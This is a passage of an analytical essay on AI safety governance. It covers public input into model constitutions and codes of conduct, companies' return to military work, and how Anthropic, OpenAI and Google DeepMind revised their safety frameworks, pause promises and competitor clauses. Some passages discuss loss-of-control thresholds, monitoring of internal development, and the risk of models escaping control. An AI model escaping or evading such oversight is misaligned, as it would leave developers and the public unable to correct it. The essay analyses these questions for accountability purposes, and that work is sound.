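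If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agree with a statement, it scores 0.72 (0.9 × 0.8), just below the cut-off of 0.723. If one group contains 65% of the voters and all of them support a statement, but only half of the other group does, the statement scores 0.5 and fails, even though more than 80% of all voters support it. Because a large minority could block a statement in this way, *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is only partly right to describe the process as a kind of majority rule. A minority too small or scattered to form its own group could not block statements like this.

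The team set the cut-off so that the public constitution would contain 95 ideas, the same number as Anthropic's. They merged similar statements and turned them into instructions, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". About half of the ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on impartiality and access for people with disabilities.

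Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the other on all nine social dimensions of a standard test and did about as well in language and mathematics. This does not prove that it followed its constitution, because nobody measured that directly. *C3AI* (2025) likewise noted that researchers had yet to study how far such models follow a particular principle.

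These were research models, but Anthropic did carry one principle from the exercise into its commercial models. The model card for Claude 3, released in March 2024, says that the company added a principle on respect for disability rights and credits this research. That is a small success for people worried about discrimination, though it came through a document on behaviour, and the safety framework did not mention the subject.

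OpenAI consulted the public about its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that about 1,000 people in 19 countries took part. They had to be able to read English, and about a third lived in the United States. Each person was given between 5 and 20 prompts chosen by OpenAI, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained the rankings, but didn't read or vote on the Spec itself.

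An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledged that the model's earlier training on human preferences had probably affected how it read the Spec, so the public's agreement with the written text may be lower than 80%. The disagreements were mostly about political, sexual and graphic content, and about criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

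Researchers turned the disagreements into proposed changes in two ways. In the first, an AI model drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written explanations supported them. The researcher could pick up subtler points, such as how participants wanted a model to treat indirect signs of suicidal intent.

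OpenAI's staff made the final decisions, adopting some proposals, deferring others and rejecting the rest. They were less willing to change the Spec's highest-ranking rules. They also considered dangers that people ranking single answers would not see, such as mass manipulation. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its safety framework four months earlier, so the framework no longer required tests for this danger before release, but staff could still weigh it against a request from the public.

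Microsoft's consultation came later and began with a finished draft. On 14 September 2026 the company published a "Humanist AI" code of conduct for its own models. It asked for feedback on the code, Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*. Microsoft had worked on the code for five to six months and consulted experts, according to *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* in The Indian Express. The company gave the public six weeks to respond. The open questions included how a model should treat someone in a sensitive state.

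The draft already contained Microsoft's main decisions. Models must accept correction and shutdown, and must fail at a task if finishing it would violate the code. Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI rulebook puts human control above everything else* lists absolute limits on weapons of mass harm, threats to child safety and large-scale manipulation. These limits rank above the wishes of business customers and users. In the 37-page text, Microsoft also tells models to discourage emotional dependence, according to InfoCom's *Η Microsoft δημοσιεύει κώδικα για ανθρώπινη εποπτεία στα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

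Microsoft promised to publish what it learned and a revised code by the end of the year, and plans to use the code in training after that. Once the revised code is published, anyone can compare it with the original. Without seeing the submissions, though, it will be hard to tell whether a change came from the public or from Microsoft's own staff.

### Legitimacy without power

None of these consultations lets the public decide whether to release a model, how much risk to accept, whom to sell to or whether to keep the rules. Sherry Arnstein's *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (1969), an essay on American city planning, classes consultation as a form of tokenism when citizens can speak but have no assurance that officials will act on what they hear. On this view, a company can call its rules public while keeping full control of them. *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs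 Architecture* (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026) applies a similar standard to the United Nations' talks on AI, arguing that people should judge them by follow-through, not attendance.

The organisers concede much of this. Huang and colleagues warned that their method didn't address a company's governance and could harmfully distract people from it. OpenAI listed legitimacy among its study's limitations, because people may find a heavily automated process hard to understand, and admitted that it never showed participants the final proposals. Both defend their work as an early experiment and have published data that others can check. Their best argument is that without such exercises a small group of employees would choose all the rules.

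That is a good reason to hold consultations, but it doesn't make them democratic. OpenAI has said that public input helps to "keep humanity in control" of AI behaviour, which greatly overstates the role of a survey whose results its staff could reject. Anthropic's experiment came closer to giving participants power, since a numerical rule decided which of the remaining statements were included. But those statements governed a model that the company did not sell. A company could easily go further by promising in advance to adopt any proposal above a set level of support, or to publish its reasons for refusing.

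### The return to military work

Military use is the clearest case of companies overriding their critics. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military applications, then gradually reversed those bans from 2024. They joined xAI and Mistral in seeking defence partnerships. OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies that November.

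Google employees won a promise on weapons in 2018, but they had no way to enforce it when Google withdrew it in 2025.

Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than remove its limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Few commitments on any subject have cost a developer so much. Yet the institute's reviewers still criticized its "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed about 120 children. Dario Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the company's system, but that the use "doesn't even violate our red lines" because a human made the final decision.

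His answer exposes two weaknesses in the limits. A company can't enforce a rule about uses it can't see. A rule that requires a human decision is met even if the person has only seconds to decide or relies on bad information. The institute asked Anthropic for stronger safeguards on military use.

The companies may have narrowed their bans on military work because they changed their minds. Many people think democracies need good military AI, especially if their rivals have it, and a ban on all military work would also rule out logistics and defence against cyberattacks. A change of mind explains less well why the frameworks leave out military use, since a company that wants to supply armed forces responsibly could still say what test a targeting system must pass.

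### Why the uptake is uneven

Ease of measurement only partly explains which concerns get thresholds. OpenAI's removal of persuasion fits that explanation, but companies set thresholds for loss of control even though it is also very hard to measure. NPR reports Stanford researcher Anka Reuel's view that nobody has worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively, and that results become less reliable as systems grow more complex. Tests of bias have existed for years. Huang and colleagues note that researchers criticize these tests as narrow, but a threshold based on a narrow test would be no worse than xAI's honesty threshold. Microsoft is also trying to measure softer qualities, starting with 15 behaviours that it breaks down into features a tester can score.

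Severity better explains why the frameworks cover weapons but not discrimination. OpenAI's framework covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, which would include an engineered pandemic but not an unfair hiring tool. A special policy for the worst disasters is reasonable, particularly when laws on employment and discrimination already cover many smaller harms. But the frameworks rarely estimate how likely a catastrophe is, so they can't show that the risks they include are greater than the ones they omit. Severity also doesn't explain how the frameworks treat military use, since wars can kill thousands.

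Technical expertise and ties to the companies helped METR and other critics who worked on weapons and loss-of-control risks. Human rights lawyers have different expertise, and the evidence they need is often scattered. Venturini and Meira point out that no single source documents harms along the AI supply chain. Better evidence might therefore help these lawyers, as it helped the auditors of face-analysis software.

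Cost best explains how companies respond to criticism of military use, because a ban gives up an entire class of customer, and that customer is also the government that could regulate the company. It is weakest at explaining their response to concerns about loss of control, since OpenAI's training halt and extra monitoring in the summer of 2026 were not cheap. But a developer has its own reasons to want models that obey it, whereas data workers' wages and what happens to a foreign army's victims do not affect whether its products work.

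## How commitments are revised after adoption

Companies can remove a concern from a safety framework after adding it, as OpenAI did with persuasion. Sometimes a company rewrites the text, which leaves a record. In other cases it keeps the text but interprets it differently, or points out that the promise was only an aim.

### Who can change the text

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, the chief executive and the employee in charge of the policy propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version by the day it takes effect and list the differences in a changelog. It does not have to give the public advance notice or get any outsider's agreement.

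A company doesn't need to amend a promise that is worded as an aim. Anthropic describes the dated goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap as "not hard commitments but rather public goals", and it grades its own progress. Such goals can still produce results. In February 2026 the company aimed to build, by January 2027, a method that could find ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters as well as everyone in its bug bounty programme combined. It was only moderately confident of succeeding, but it finished in October, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. It might not have promised as much if failure had counted as a breach, but the same wording lets a company miss an inconvenient goal without breaking its word.

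Anthropic's training delay and 14-day wait of November 2026 are even looser. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Dario Amodei presented them as experiments rather than permanent commitments, though he hopes to formalise such steps over time.

### Who decides that a threshold has been reached

Whether Anthropic has reached its threshold for automated AI research can depend a lot on interpretation. A model meets the threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The company also meets it if the pace of AI progress doubles, automation plausibly caused much of the doubling, and even faster progress seems likely to follow.

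Anthropic measures progress in multiples of effective compute. If a normal year's progress is equivalent to a ninefold increase, doubling the pace makes it 81-fold, because the second ninefold gain multiplies the first. In August 2026 Anthropic said the acceleration was less than twofold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR saw the private figures and calculated that they implied a factor of 1.97. In this example, that would be about a 76-fold gain.

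METR's evaluators agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low. But they thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

Anthropic changed its definition of "doubling" twice that year. In April, after readers pointed out that the word could refer to researchers' productivity, it specified that the pace of progress must double. That is probably a harder test to meet, since twice the work doesn't necessarily bring twice the progress. In July it ruled out cases in which AI only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere. Suppose progress would be 5 units a year without AI's help, the best past rate was 10, and the actual rate is 12. AI has more than doubled the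 pace, but the company has not reached the threshold, because the actual rate is less than twice the best past rate.

Anthropic declared on 10 November that it had met the threshold, so it evidently had not defined the threshold to be impossible to meet, even though the timing of the July edit looks suspicious. The edit took effect a week before the date METR examined.

Anthropic announced its finding on AI R&D acceleration in an amendment to its share filing. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic based the finding on what it expected from future models. This is the cautious approach, because test results can confirm an acceleration only after the research behind it is over. But Anthropic's redactions to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) included forecasts for those models,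 so outsiders cannot check the reasoning.

The finding didn't oblige Anthropic to stop. At this threshold, the company plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for threats, run ambitious security projects, and get outside reviews of its risk reports. Until February 2026, its policy had a similar threshold that required it to have safeguards in place.

### What changed in the three main frameworks

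"Stronger" in this table means that the company must do or disclose more, and "weaker" that it has more freedom.

| Version | Main change | Direction | Company's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | Stronger | Progress could outpace safety testing |
| | Allows six months between tests instead of three, and drops the sixfold safety buffer | Weaker | Deadlines rushed the tests, and nobody could calculate the buffer reliably |
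| | Autonomous replication now triggers more tests, not automatic safeguards | Weaker | The first threshold was lower than the danger justified |
| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Adds a threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Stronger | To clarify which abilities need more than existing safeguards |
| | Drops the promise to define the next level's tests in advance | Weaker | Dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels |
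| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | No longer requires security against sophisticated insiders | Weaker | Few employees could steal a model, and jailbreaks were the likelier route to misuse |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Drops the promise to stop whatever rivals do | Weaker | A lone pause could leave careless developers in front |
| | Adds regular risk reports and a roadmap | Stronger | To make its decisions more transparent |
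| Anthropic 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | The trust can request outside reviews and must approve the reviewers | Stronger | None given |
| | Redefines the automated research threshold twice | Unclear | The idea had proved hard to define |
| | Guarantees full risk reports to at least 200 employees, not all cleared staff | Weaker | Some material is too sensitive for a growing company |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Drops persuasion, and required tests of fine-tuned models | Weaker | Usage rules and monitoring would cover persuasion |
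| | Moves autonomous replication to a research list without thresholds, and tracks AI self-improvement | Unclear | The listed dangers did not yet meet its criteria for tracking |
| | Lets OpenAI adjust safeguards if a rival lacks them | Weaker | A rival's release limits what OpenAI's safeguards can achieve |
| OpenAI, November 2026 (separate statement) | Describes a safety review at each stage from research to release | Unclear | To manage risk before release as well as at release |
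| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommends a security level for each threshold | Stronger | To put the strongest security where theft would do most harm |
| | Says its adoption of the protocols may depend on other companies | Weaker | The measures work best if everyone adopts them |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Removes that sentence but can still adjust security in light of rival models | Unclear | Extra security achieves little if similar models lack it |
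| | Adds a threshold for harmful manipulation | Stronger | Models might change people's beliefs on a large scale |

When they revised their commitments, the companies mostly added thresholds and disclosure and removed fixed numbers, deadlines and conditions for stopping. Anthropic and OpenAI both downgraded autonomous replication, the danger most closely associated with METR's early tests. Anthropic admitted that it had set its threshold for this danger partly to have one in place while it learned more.

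Critics objected to how companies removed promises as well as to what they removed. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its fourth safety level by the time it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 the company released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without the detailed warning tests it had promised for the fourth. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated". On its policy web page, Anthropic announces a March 2025 promise to reconsider its thresholds whenever it upgrades its safeguards, but doesn't mention the promise this replaced. Readers have to open the policy's change log to find it.

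Companies made very few of the revisions in response to a named critic. The closest case is Anthropic's April 2026 edit, which the company credited to unnamed "readers". The edit also made clear that Anthropic could pause development even when the policy didn't require it to.

California's SB 53 makes published frameworks binding, which gives companies a reason to keep two sets of documents. Anthropic addresses such laws in separate compliance documents. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz reports a complaint from Nathan Calvin of Encode that Anthropic was the first company to write a weaker framework for compliance, with no binding provisions on internal use of models. If Calvin is right, a court might not enforce the text that Anthropic's critics care about most.

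### The promise to stop

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training" if its models outgrew its safety procedures, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 replaced that promise with recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic said it could not commit to following alone.

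Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a model that meets the automated research threshold, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

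Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor is careless, or in which nobody can tell whether any competitor is. This situation is the most likely and probably the most dangerous. In cases the promises don't cover, Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing. If it goes ahead mainly because rivals pose similar risks, the board and the trust must both approve the risk report, and the company must publicly explain the comparison.

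Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic also said it had learned about the policy's shortcomings from two years' experience. Someone who worked with METR on the 2023 proposal writes in the forum post *responsible scaling policy v3* that one original goal was to make developers work urgently on safeguards. Dated goals might achieve that without a threat to stop.

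In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz replied that Anthropic had broken promises people had relied on, which would make it harder for companies and governments to trust each other. But he thanked the company for admitting it in advance. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research nonprofit, also thought honesty about constraints was better than promises nobody would keep. But in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, it worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

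OpenAI has also narrowed its condition for stopping development. In 2023 it promised not to continue developing a model whose risk remained above High after safeguards. The 2025 framework instead requires it to halt development at the Critical threshold until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI writes that specification itself, and it had safeguards ready when GPT-6 Astra crossed the threshold.

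### When a rival has weaker safeguards

*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a GovAI brief by Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), found that by October 2025 at least six of the thirteen organisations with frameworks had said or implied that they would consider rivals' models when judging their own risk. In 2023, Anthropic allowed for this only in an extreme emergency. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to act.

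OpenAI's 2025 clause has stricter conditions. The company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce it. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Meta built the comparison with other models into its thresholds, so a model is critical only if a catastrophe would not happen without it.

The reasoning is sensible in some cases. If a terrorist can already get the same help from an unprotected model, blocking him on a protected one achieves little. But Williams and colleagues point out that he may not know about the other model, may find it harder to use, or may get further by combining the two. The argument is weaker still for accidents. If a chatbot gives dangerous health advice, the harm grows with the number of people using it. If two models each have a 1% chance of escaping control,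 the chance that at least one will is roughly twice as high as with one model.

Companies would also have to judge a rival's abilities and safeguards from outside, though they struggle to assess their own. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading a regulator to relax safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

When several developers loosen their safeguards, the combined increase in risk can be harmful even if each developer judges its own effect accurately. Suppose three invented developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, each cause an average of one serious incident per century. Each considers an increase of up to 10% in the industry's total incident rate too small to matter, and they loosen their safeguards one after another.

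| Incidents per century | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Alder loosens | 1.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.30 |
| Birch loosens | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 3.63 |
| Cedar loosens | 1.30 | 1.33 | 1.36 | 3.99 |

One round raises the total by a third. After three rounds, the total is about 7.1, more than double the starting figure, although no single decision raises it by more than a tenth. Williams and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" effect.

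OpenAI's condition would slow the process, because a company that must stay safer than its rival can't loosen its commitments first. But if Cedar had no such condition and went to 1.30, Alder and Birch could follow to just below that, so the least careful company would set the limit for everyone. A better rule would measure all increases against the original 3.00 and have the companies share one allowance. Once Alder had used the 0.30, Birch and Cedar could not loosen their commitments at all. Someone would have to track the increases, but no organization is responsible for doing so.

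Google DeepMind removed its broadest sentence about rivals a month before GovAI published the brief, so the brief cannot explain the change. Conditional promises are better used to reward rivals for being careful. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors does this, unlike its 2024 clause, which let it follow careless ones.

### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by that month. The promise was unusually measurable, but it was smaller than it sounded because the amount was fixed at the 2023 level. If OpenAI's computing power grew tenfold over the four years, that amount would be 2% of the later total.

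Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, both left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen people, that the team never received anything close to the 20% of computing power OpenAI had promised it, and that the company repeatedly turned down its requests.

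In August 2024 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", and presented this as what it had promised in July 2023. Read literally, the new version could involve more computing power, since it wasn't limited to what the company had in 2023. But it covered all safety work, not just research on controlling superintelligence, so it could include filters for products already on sale. Altman gave no figures that would let anyone check either version.

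### How to tell learning from retreat

Companies can fairly reply that they revise commitments as they learn, since the early thresholds were guesses and a rule is no protection if it can't be followed. Anthropic's review of its first year supports this up to a point. The company admitted that it had finished one set of tests three days late, that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that the tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. If nobody could calculate the buffer, keeping it would have given false reassurance. But a three-day delay hardly requires adding three months to the interval between tests, even if rushed tests are worse.

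New evidence is a weaker defence for revising promises about conduct than for revising technical thresholds. Researchers can discover that a threshold for biological weapons is in the wrong place, but it was already well known in 2023 that stopping alone would be expensive. When Anthropic revised its promise in 2026, it acknowledged that the situation it feared, in which it paused and careless rivals overtook it, had "not yet arisen". Its forecast of how competitors and governments would behave had changed. That can be a good reason to change a promise, but it is also the reason one would expect from a company under commercial pressure.

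Four signs would help outsiders judge a revision:

- The company gives notice well before the old rule would apply to a model. A change made days before a release suggests that the company could not meet its own standard.
- It publishes reasons that others can check, and tells readers what it removed as well as what it added. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on recent changes to the policy, which is good practice.
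- Someone outside the company reviews the change and can impose a consequence. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, treats the power to impose consequences as a necessary part of accountability, and considers AI companies' voluntary commitments the weakest institutional design of the six arrangements he compared.
- Over several versions, rules on the same subject become stricter as well as looser. More disclosure doesn't make up for a weaker condition for stopping.

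None of the revisions required an outsider's approval, so the other signs have to distinguish between them.

| Revision | Timing | Reasons | Changes in the other direction | Looks more like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's longer test interval, 2024 | After a missed deadline | Specific, from a year's experience | Requires a positive case that a model is far from danger | Learning |
| Anthropic's exclusion of insiders, 2025 | Eight days before it released a model under the standard | Specific, but hard for outsiders to check | None on insider theft | Retreat |
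| Anthropic's promise to stop, 2026 | Before it had to choose, by its own account | Detailed, but based on a forecast about rivals | Promises to delay in two situations | An open retreat |
| Anthropic's automated research threshold, 2026 | Shortly before a close judgment | Detailed | Later declared it met on expectations alone | Probably learning |
| OpenAI's computing power, 2024 | After staff had complained | None for the wider purpose | Possibly a larger total | Retreat |

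Anthropic's 14-day wait could be the next test of how commitments are revised. If Anthropic writes the wait into its policy, removing it will require a board vote, and the company will have to record the change.
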